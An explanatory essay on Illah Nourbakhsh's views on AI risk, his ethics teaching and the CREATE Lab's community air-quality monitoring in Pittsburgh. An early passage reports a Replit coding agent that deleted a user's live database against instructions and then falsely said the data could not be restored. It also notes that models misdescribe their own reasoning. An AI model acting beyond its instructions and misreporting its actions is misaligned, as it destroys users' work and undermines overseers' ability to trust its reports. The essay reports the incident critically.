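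Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, looked inside a smaller model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When it added 36 and 59, one internal process estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one, which is a correct way to add but not the one it had used.

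Models may have some real access to their own workings. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey planted a concept in a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a model that is good at a task may still explain poorly how it did it. People also give confident but mistaken explanations of their own behavior, which is why courts want documents as well as testimony.

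An incident in July 2025 shows why this matters. A coding agent from the company Replit deleted the software investor Jason Lemkin's live database, despite instructions to change nothing. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it told him that the data could not be restored, but he was able to recover it.

The feasible version of Nourbakhsh's rule is therefore to keep independent records. A log can record which instruction an agent received, what it read and which command it ran. Logs provide much less information about the agent's goals, which Nourbakhsh most wants to ask about.

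### The singularity and "small train wrecks"

Nourbakhsh defines the technological singularity as the point at which computers can invent technology that surpasses what their makers created. The forecasts he mentions in 2015 range from an age of leisure to Kurzweil's software-based immortality. He says such long-term visions can distract from the "small train wrecks" that will follow from the spread of mediocre robot intelligence. His examples are driverless cars that join in their owners' fights over parking spots and customers who argue with robot mechanics about bad repairs.

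The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick made a similar complaint in WBUR's *Are we thinking about AI the wrong way?* (2025), saying that public conversation dwells too much on catastrophe and too little on making AI work for people. But Mollick also expects that "everything will change all at once," so he is not predicting mediocrity. The two concerns often come up at the same event. Robinsonjohnson (2025), in *From emotional bonds with chatbots to the impact of AI on government*, described a Carnegie Mellon summit at which Carol J. Smith compared releasing AI to letting unregulated microwaves into kitchens. Smith was debating Zico Kolter, a colleague who sits on OpenAI's board, and someone then asked Kolter for his probability of doom.

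People who prioritize the risks of advanced AI point to the size of the possible loss. Even a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to an expected 80 million deaths. They also argue that people need to do the safety work beforehand. A town can repair a badly designed crossing after the first accident, but if people lose control of a system that plans and persuades better than they do, they may never get the chance to correct the mistake. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

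This argument assumes that the probability is more than a guess and that some work done today would lower it. Nourbakhsh's essay makes a claim about attention and disputes neither premise, so researchers can test his claim separately. Hoes and Gilardi did this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. Headlines about AI catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is decent evidence that such headlines don't distract the public, but it leaves open whether legislators and funders, who have limited time and money, get distracted.

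"Mediocre" is also a much less accurate description of AI now than it was in 2015, as the past year's gains on the Remote Labor Index show. The singularity as he defines it may also be less remote than the talk of immortality suggests, since an AI system that invented a better way to train AI than its makers could would come close to meeting his definition. People who worry about advanced AI have a stronger case now than when he wrote.

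The train wrecks Nourbakhsh describes have happened too, and some are much worse than a fight over a parking spot. They also seem less separate from the larger danger than he implies. The Replit agent exceeded its instructions and then gave a false report, but the harm was limited to one man, who lost some data. People who worry about the larger danger fear the same two faults in a far more capable system with access to a power grid. Better records and clearer limits on what agents may do would help with both problems.

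### Training engineers in ethics

Nourbakhsh's remedy starts with educating the people who design robots. In the 2015 essay, subtitled *All Too Inhuman*, he argues that robots have no innate drive to respect privacy or human life, so much depends on how much their creators know and care about these. Hardly any American robotics degrees required in-depth study of ethics. Civil engineers have to study ethics because a badly designed bridge can kill people, and he wants every computer science student to study it too, along with some sociology.

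The comparison with civil engineers leaves out licensing, which is part of what makes them careful. A licensed engineer in the United States personally approves the plans for a public bridge and can lose the license for negligence. A course can teach robotics graduates to recognize a problem with a product, but they usually have no such authority to stop it, and if they object, their employer can give the job to someone else.

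Nourbakhsh, a roboticist, and Keating, a literary scholar, began teaching their course together in the fall of 2017. It had 32 first-year students, half from computer science and robotics and half from the humanities and social sciences. According to Keating's account in *R. U. Robot Ready?* (Liberal Education, 2019), students compared *R.U.R.*, the play that introduced the word "robot", with *Marjorie Prime*, watched episodes of *Black Mirror* and visited companies developing self-driving cars. In "futuring" assignments, groups invented stories about how people and machines might live together.

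The method comes from the critic Raymond Williams, whose *Keywords* traces how the meanings of important words changed. In 2019 four students tried it in a research course while reading about robot tutors. One took "agency" to mean the ability to act and bring about change, and asked how a robot could have it. The word had also been used for a different question, whether a child taught by a robot comes to feel less able to act.

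Nourbakhsh and Keating take their main example from press coverage of IBM's Watson, a question-answering system that the company adapted for medicine. A user said that Watson could "read, understand and learn." Nourbakhsh and Keating note that experts at a conference called such systems tools, and that "Watson" was a name for many separate products, each with its own data. In an online teaching guide, Nourbakhsh makes the same complaint about robotics, saying that misleading labels have confused the public and policymakers about what inventions will do.

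They set these verbs beside the autobiography of Frederick Douglass, who was born into slavery in Maryland. Sophia Auld, in whose home he was sent to live, began teaching him the alphabet, but her husband stopped the lessons on the grounds that reading would make Douglass "forever unfit" to be a slave. Reading was a way for Douglass to claim a standing that the law denied him, whereas Watson's "reading" gave it no claim on anybody.

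Nourbakhsh and Keating say plainly that machines differ from enslaved people because machines aren't human. The comparison could easily offend, and it would be a bad one if it treated machines as a new oppressed class. They use it to contrast slaveholders, who used people as tools while denying that those people had intelligence or agency, with journalists, who now readily attribute both to a product. This contrast gives students a good reason to distrust the journalists' vocabulary, but determining whether some future machine really understands what it reads would take evidence about the machine.

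### *AI and Humanity*

The course became a 160-page textbook, *AI and Humanity* (2020), with discussion questions, reading lists and exercises in journal writing and concept mapping. Its library record lists six chapters. The first is about technology's place in society, and the next four cover work and identity, inequality, surveillance, and weapons. The last looks at how people can shape what comes next. The book's readings include Simon Head's *Mindless*, on surveillance and automation at Amazon.

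Its technical examples range from the Roomba to the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles over an area, detects the signal of an enemy radar and dives into it. Both machines sense something, apply rules and act without human approval, but a mistake by the Roomba leaves dirt on the floor, while one by the Harpy can kill people near the wrong transmitter. The Harpy also shows a weakness in the 2015 proposal. It has no face and follows fixed directions, so it could pass as an acceptable appliance, even though how human a machine seems is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

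A Goodreads reviewer who was also reviewing *AI and Humanity* for an academic journal praised the idea but found the book's suggestions "a little underdeveloped."

Nourbakhsh told Henninger that "the students love" the course. The published accounts of it list learning goals, such as describing historical struggles over power, but don't report measurements of what students learned. The course therefore remains unproven by the standard he sets for his own research. Finding out whether its graduates went on to build different machines would be even harder than measuring what they learned.

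A later course tried to spread the teaching further. Dean and Nourbakhsh had their students write ethics lessons because, according to *Teaching Ethics by Teaching Ethics Pedagogy*, computer science instructors have neither the time nor the expertise to write them. In the spring 2021 version, Carnegie Mellon University's *16-735 Ethics and Robotics* (2021), students worked on each project with the instructor of another robotics course. This could reach students who would never choose an ethics class.

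### The interview archive and his recent statements

Nourbakhsh and Keating also recorded interviews with 22 people, mostly AI researchers, and put the videos and transcripts online in 2020. *Leading AI Scholars Featured in New Oral Archive* (Spice, 2020) lists Microsoft's Eric Horvitz and several Carnegie Mellon professors among them. Nourbakhsh said the archive was "not a history project," because he wanted AI's founders to criticize the field and talk about its future.

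The researchers in Carnegie Mellon University's *Related Textbook, "AI and Humanity" Will Be Published Next Month* do not all share Nourbakhsh's worries. Daniela Rus of MIT looks forward to garbage cans that take themselves out. Barbara Grosz of Harvard objects to customer service lines where a computer answers first and a person steps in only when it fails. She would have the person answer with the computer's help, which would also make it clearer who is responsible for the call. Moshe Vardi of Rice University opposes human rights for both robots and corporations, arguing that giving these rights away erodes them.

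Nourbakhsh has continued to speak about AI, but he does not appear to have published an essay or detailed interview on generative AI since 2023. West Virginia University announced him as the keynote speaker for a teacher training day on July 25, 2025. The university's *AI and Education*, an undated notice of a talk by him, lists generative AI in the classroom and "key mythologies of AI" among the topics. It does not identify the beliefs he considers myths or include his recommendations for teachers.

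## Community empowerment and the CREATE Lab's air-quality projects

Teaching ethics to engineers leaves the technology in their hands. Nourbakhsh's other remedy is to give some of it to people who live with a problem such as dirty air, so that they can document it and press for change themselves. He calls this community empowerment. *Empowering Local Communities Using Artificial Intelligence* (Hsu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), which Nourbakhsh co-wrote, defines it as "a process of yielding agency to communities" so that they can produce evidence with technology and data and use that evidence to argue for new policies.

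### From cheap sensors to a voice with regulators

A family near a factory may smell sulfur, but a regulator wants to know when the smell came, what was in the air and where it came from. Answering those questions used to take instruments, specialists and months of recording, which firms and agencies could afford but residents could not. In his 2014 essay, Nourbakhsh argues that cheap sensors, networks and data processors remove much of this obstacle. Residents can then collect their own evidence, which officials find harder to dismiss than complaints.

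Nourbakhsh forecast in an essay that by 2035 communities would have "as much power as governments and corporations" in collecting and interpreting data and using it to campaign. In the same essay he describes his idea of a labor-to-capital pump, and he ends without saying whether inequality or empowerment will prevail.

Sensors get cheaper for companies too, so falling prices alone won't close the gap between what companies and residents know. A steel company with thousands of sensors and a staff of analysts will still know far more than its neighbors. Parity is more plausible for a narrow purpose, because residents only need enough data to show that the plant broke its permit on a particular day. Cheap sensors also don't guarantee that anyone with authority will act on that evidence.

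### How the lab chooses its projects

Nourbakhsh founded the CREATE Lab in 2000. Randy Sargent and Anne Wright, who had worked with him at NASA, joined in 2009, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Carnegie Mellon's CREATE Lab* (2020). The staff form long relationships with community organizations, ask what would help them and only then build something. "We're not providing solutions," project manager Ryan Hoffman said. The result may involve very little technology. For a project called Hear Me, volunteers interviewed thousands of young people around Pittsburgh, and the public could listen to their stories through soup-can telephones in parks and coffee shops. When the city was choosing a police chief, the selection committee heard the young people's opinions.

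In *When Human-Computer Interaction Meets Community Citizen Science*, Hsu and Nourbakhsh (2019) distinguish community citizen science from ordinary citizen science. Residents set the question in community citizen science, whereas in a project like Galaxy Zoo, scientists set it and volunteers classify galaxies online. The paper's example is Woburn, Massachusetts, where residents recruited epidemiologists to study a cluster of childhood leukemia near contaminated wells. Hsu and Nourbakhsh warn that "parachuting" technology into a community without careful thought can do irreversible harm.

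Working this way is hard for a university. Hsu and colleagues report that many Pittsburgh residents said scientists treated them as experimental subjects. Residents also need a system that works reliably, while a researcher can publish a paper about a prototype and move on. Someone has to keep paying engineers to maintain the system after the grant runs out.

### Watching the Shenango coke plant

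The Shenango Coke Works stood on an island in the Ohio River just west of Pittsburgh and baked coal into coke, a fuel for making steel. *Community-Empowered Air Quality Monitoring System* (Hsu, Dille et al., 2017) reports that 70,000 residents suffered from its pollution. Some of them had formed a group, Allegheny County Clean Air Now (ACCAN), and were already petitioning the authorities. But smoke leaked from the plant at irregular times, and residents struggled to tell officials exactly when a leak had happened or how it had affected their air.

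In January 2015 the lab put a camera in a volunteer's home and pointed it at the plant. It took a picture every five seconds, about 17,000 a day, and software turned these into a video that people could zoom into and search. Residents were excited and emailed each other screenshots, but a still picture didn't show how long the smoke lasted, and no picture showed what people were breathing. The lab added a tool for cutting short animations from the video, fine-particle readings from the health department's station, and an online form where members rated bad smells from 1 to 5.

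Searching the video by eye took far too long, so the lab wrote software that counted the smoke pixels in each daytime frame and made animations of likely leaks. The official station reported only once an hour, which was too slow to catch a short leak, so the lab also installed six commercial sensors that reported every minute, in places that volunteers offered. A map showed the wind.

A resident who smelled sulfur could now check whether the plant had just emitted smoke, whether the wind was blowing from it and whether the nearest sensor's particle reading had jumped. Each of these is weak evidence alone; for example, a passing truck can also raise the particle count. When all three agree, the plant is by far the most likely source.

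Between August 2015 and July 2016, people viewed the software's animations 11,043 times and residents' animations 477 times. They mostly looked at a resident's animation within a day of the leak, and went to the software's a week or more later to review what had happened.

### Smell Pittsburgh

In the fall of 2016 the lab extended smell reporting from one neighborhood to the whole city with a phone app. In the app, described in *Smell Pittsburgh* (Hsu, Cross and colleagues, 2020), users rate the air from 1 ("just fine") to 5 ("about as bad as it gets") and can describe the smell and any symptoms. The phone adds the time and location. The system sends the report to the Allegheny County Health Department and shows it on a public map as a colored triangle, moved slightly to protect the user's privacy. The map also shows wind and official particle readings, and users can play back a whole day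 to see where complaints appeared.

The app also predicts what the researchers call smell events. An event occurs when the ratings of 3 or more that residents submit over the next eight hours add up to more than 40. Nine reports of the worst smell would be enough. Every hour, the model takes the time, the date and recent readings from twelve government stations, including wind and gases such as hydrogen sulfide. It runs them through 1,000 decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions about the readings, and combines the trees' predictions. The system retrains the model every Sunday night on data from the previous 48 weeks.

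In tests on later weeks, 87% of the daytime events that the model predicted did happen (its precision). It predicted 59% of the daytime events that happened (its recall), so about four in ten arrive without an alert.

The model predicts complaints, not exactly pollution, and its alerts prompt people to report what they smell. Users sent a median of 16 reports in the two hours after a correct prediction and 3 after an event the model missed. The difference shrank but remained when the researchers adjusted for pollution levels and time of day. An alert may therefore help cause the event it predicts, which would inflate the model's measured precision for the months after these alerts began in January 2018.

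Better evidence that the reports track something real comes from a simpler model, a single decision tree, which explained about 30% of the events by a combination of hydrogen sulfide and wind direction. Hydrogen sulfide smells of rotten eggs, a phrase users often wrote in their reports, and government instruments measure it independently of those reports.

Smell Pittsburgh clearly produced more data, but it is harder to establish whether it made residents more confident, led officials to act or made the air cleaner. Users sent 8,720 reports in 2017, compared with the 796 complaints that the health department had collected in 2016, 45% of which had no location. By June 2019 the project had 6,670 users and 26,556 reports.

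### Whether residents became more confident

The Shenango researchers surveyed ACCAN's members to find out whether the system had raised their awareness of air pollution, their belief that the group could reach its goal, and their sense of community. They emailed the survey to the 83 people in the group's online forum and handed out paper copies at a meeting. Of the 24 replies, 18 were usable. Members rated themselves from 1 to 5 as they had been before learning about the system and as they were afterwards. Belief in the group rose by an average of 0.53 points and sense of community by 0.56. Awareness hardly changed, probably because the respondents had attended an average of eight monthly meetings in 2015 and already knew about the smoke.

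Both ratings relied on memory. Some members mentioned the plant's closure in their comments, so they answered after the group had got what it wanted. A success like that will make people more confident in their group, whether or not the group had used a camera. The survey is therefore weak evidence for the technology, and Hsu and colleagues call their own statistical conclusion weak because the sample was so small.

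No similar victory complicated the results of the Smell Pittsburgh survey in spring 2018. Advocacy groups distributed it, and 25 people gave usable answers. By their own recollection, again, their median confidence that they could do something about air quality rose from 3.50 to 4.13 on the same scale. One was delighted to see other reports appear on the map ("Wow! I'm not alone!"). Another wondered "why bother?" after sending dozens of reports over more than a year without hearing from the health department.

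Hsu and Nourbakhsh argue that a randomized trial would be impractical because news spreads between neighbors, and unethical because it would keep information about the air from a control group. They also reject comparing a community that has the tool with one still waiting for it, since no two communities are alike. This is a good objection to comparing two places, but it is much weaker if the lab introduces a tool in twenty neighborhoods in random order. The differences between neighborhoods would then largely average out, and everyone would eventually get the tool.

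### What officials did

In November 2015 ACCAN met officials from the health department and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in a local church and projected hundreds of smoke animations onto a screen. The acting head of the EPA's regional air division called what he saw "totally unacceptable." The EPA agreed to continue reviewing whether the plant was complying with a 2012 legal settlement. In July 2018 activists brought the county's Board of Health a 230-foot paper scroll of more than 11,000 complaints from Smell Pittsburgh. The health department's deputy director for environmental health said that coke plants would face stricter standards.

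Getting a regulator to say such things in public is a real achievement for a group of residents. But the EPA promised only to continue a review, and neither study compared inspections or fines before and after the meetings, so the evidence shows that officials responded to the data but not that they enforced the law differently because of it.

### Why the plant closed

A month after the church meeting, Shenango's owner announced that the plant would close. Several ACCAN members credited the animations, and one called them "a tipping point for the plant's shutdown."

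The owner blamed a "sharp downturn in the North American steel industry" (DTE Energy Services, 2015). The plant's main customer, AK Steel, was shutting down the furnace that burned Shenango's coke (Aupperlee, *DTE will shut down Shenango coke plant near Pittsburgh in mid-January*). The Pittsburgh radio station WESA reported that the plant had six buyers in 2012, two in 2015 and finally none. A month before the announcement, around the time of the church meeting, the company had said it was committed to keeping the plant open, and it planned to spend another $41 million there by 2018.

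Pressure from residents may have contributed to the closure, because the prospect of more fines gives an owner less reason to keep a struggling plant open. A review, *Health and economic benefits of energy, urban planning, and food interventions*, lists both community pressure and the decline of domestic steel as factors that hastened the shutdown. But well before the lab installed its camera, residents had protested for years and the owner had agreed, in 2012, to pay $1.75 million over pollution complaints. A plant with no customers would almost certainly have closed anyway, so the closure can't be credited to the monitoring.

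Researchers at New York University found that the closure immediately reduced air pollution. The reduction lasted at least until the end of 2018, and emergency visits for heart problems also fell (NYU Langone). Respiratory emergency visits fell by about 20% within the first few weeks, according to the American Thoracic Society (2025). Because these studies measured the effects of shutting down a large polluter, they are strong evidence that the residents were right about the plant, but not that monitoring cleans the air.

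### Who takes part

Smell Pittsburgh's users were self-selected and amounted to about 2% of the city's 300,000 people. The most active 9% sent more than half of the reports, while 45% sent none and only looked at the map. All but one survey respondent had at least a bachelor's degree, which Hsu, Cross and colleagues say is not typical of the region.

Unequal participation distorts the map. A neighborhood with many activists will fill with triangles on a mildly smelly day, while one with worse air and few users can look clean. If the health department sent inspectors to the places with the most complaints, the app could draw attention away from the people with the least power. Government and lab sensors partly correct for this, but only where someone has installed them.

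### Horning's objections and the workers at Shenango

The lab's practice partly answers Horning's charge of paternalism. At Shenango, residents started the campaign, chose which parts of the video the software should analyze, and preferred that it miss some smoke rather than raise false alarms. Anyone can download the smell reports. But the university built the system and ran it on its own servers, so residents depended on the lab in a way that BumBot's builder did not depend on anyone.

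Hsu and Nourbakhsh praise a project that goes further, in which the group Public Lab supplies inexpensive balloon-mapping tools. Residents can use these to photograph land from above, whether to document a protest or to check if a drainage ditch is absorbing pollution. They don't need continuing help from experts, which is much closer to what Horning wants.

Horning's political objection is harder to answer. Nourbakhsh writes that the goals of institutions never quite match "those of society as a whole," and Horning replies that society as a whole is "always fractious." People were divided over the closure of the Shenango plant, which employed 173 people. The workers' union president told Aupperlee, "It's like a funeral here," when the news came. Ted Popovich, a co-founder of ACCAN whose heart disease the plant's pollution made worse, called the closure an "early Christmas present."

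The 2021 definition of a community covers people who are affected by a problem and dedicated to getting it resolved. It would exclude a coke worker who wanted the plant to stay open, even if he lived next door to Popovich and breathed the same air. But the lab doesn't claim to be neutral. Hsu and colleagues describe the Shenango system as "adversarial design," intended to challenge the balance of power rather than build consensus. The lab knowingly takes a side, but who should decide which side receives engineering help remains an open question.

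### The Center for Shared Prosperity

The Center for Shared Prosperity, which Nourbakhsh directs, gives outsiders a share in such decisions. It opened in April 2021 with $30 million over six years from The Heinz Endowments, according to Carnegie Mellon University. A 37-member committee chooses its projects, in areas such as housing, transportation and health care. WESA (2021) reported that members come from the university, the foundation, schools, racial justice groups, nonprofits, and housing and transit campaigns. Residents' groups therefore have a say before a project begins, although the university and its funder are also represented on the committee.

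The center promised "measurable progress" toward greater prosperity for the region's residents, but its early accounts of itself mostly describe how it works. The Center for Shared Prosperity's *Fiscal Year 2023 Annual Report* (2023) explains that the first annual report focused on internal structures and the second on making projects "systemic." One concrete result is a grant program that, according to Kish, paid a first group of six students to do projects with local organizations. The program is useful, but it is small relative to $30 million and provides little evidence of whether residents have become better off.

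### Pollution plumes in 2,572 urban areas

The lab's air-quality work now extends worldwide. It had already built Plume Pittsburgh, a website that shows daily emissions from three local steel industry plants, as PublicSource reported. In September 2025 Climate TRACE, a coalition co-founded by Al Gore that tracks greenhouse gas emissions, used the lab's modeling in a similar map of 9,560 facilities in 2,572 urban areas. Climate TRACE (2025) calculated that 1.6 billion people live within the plumes. About 900 million of them are exposed to plumes from "super emitters," the top tenth of the fine-particle sources it tracks.

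The map shows a simulation, according to Climate TRACE's *Plumes Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). The lab starts with an estimate of the fine particles a facility emits in a month and assumes a steady rate of release. A weather model then simulates how the particles spread across the city on each day of 2024. At launch, users could watch two of those days, one with typical exposure and one with the worst. In an interview with Climate TRACE (2026), the lab's software engineer Amy Gottsegen said the tool lets people see where and when the risk to their health is highest. It is better at showing where than when, because residents can't use a simulation of a day in 2024 to decide whether to close their windows on a given night.

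Because the tool assumes steady emissions, it would also miss the kind of leak that ACCAN caught on camera. People in Karachi, where by its estimate 18.4 million are in the path of the plumes, can use it to see which facilities are likely to affect them, but not whether a particular plant broke a rule on a particular morning. Outside the United States, its weather data are coarser, with a grid of 25 to 28 kilometers instead of 3. The tool also leaves out traffic and fires. The launch figures count people exposed and don't measure whether anyone has used the map to get emissions reduced.

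The tool is partly encouraging for Nourbakhsh's 2035 forecast, because anyone with a browser can now see an estimate that few city governments could have produced in 2014. But a factory's owner can measure its emissions every hour, while the public gets a monthly average. When the map came out, Climate TRACE had also not yet released the underlying yearly pollution grids for outsiders to analyze. Communities have gained a great deal of information but are still well short of parity.
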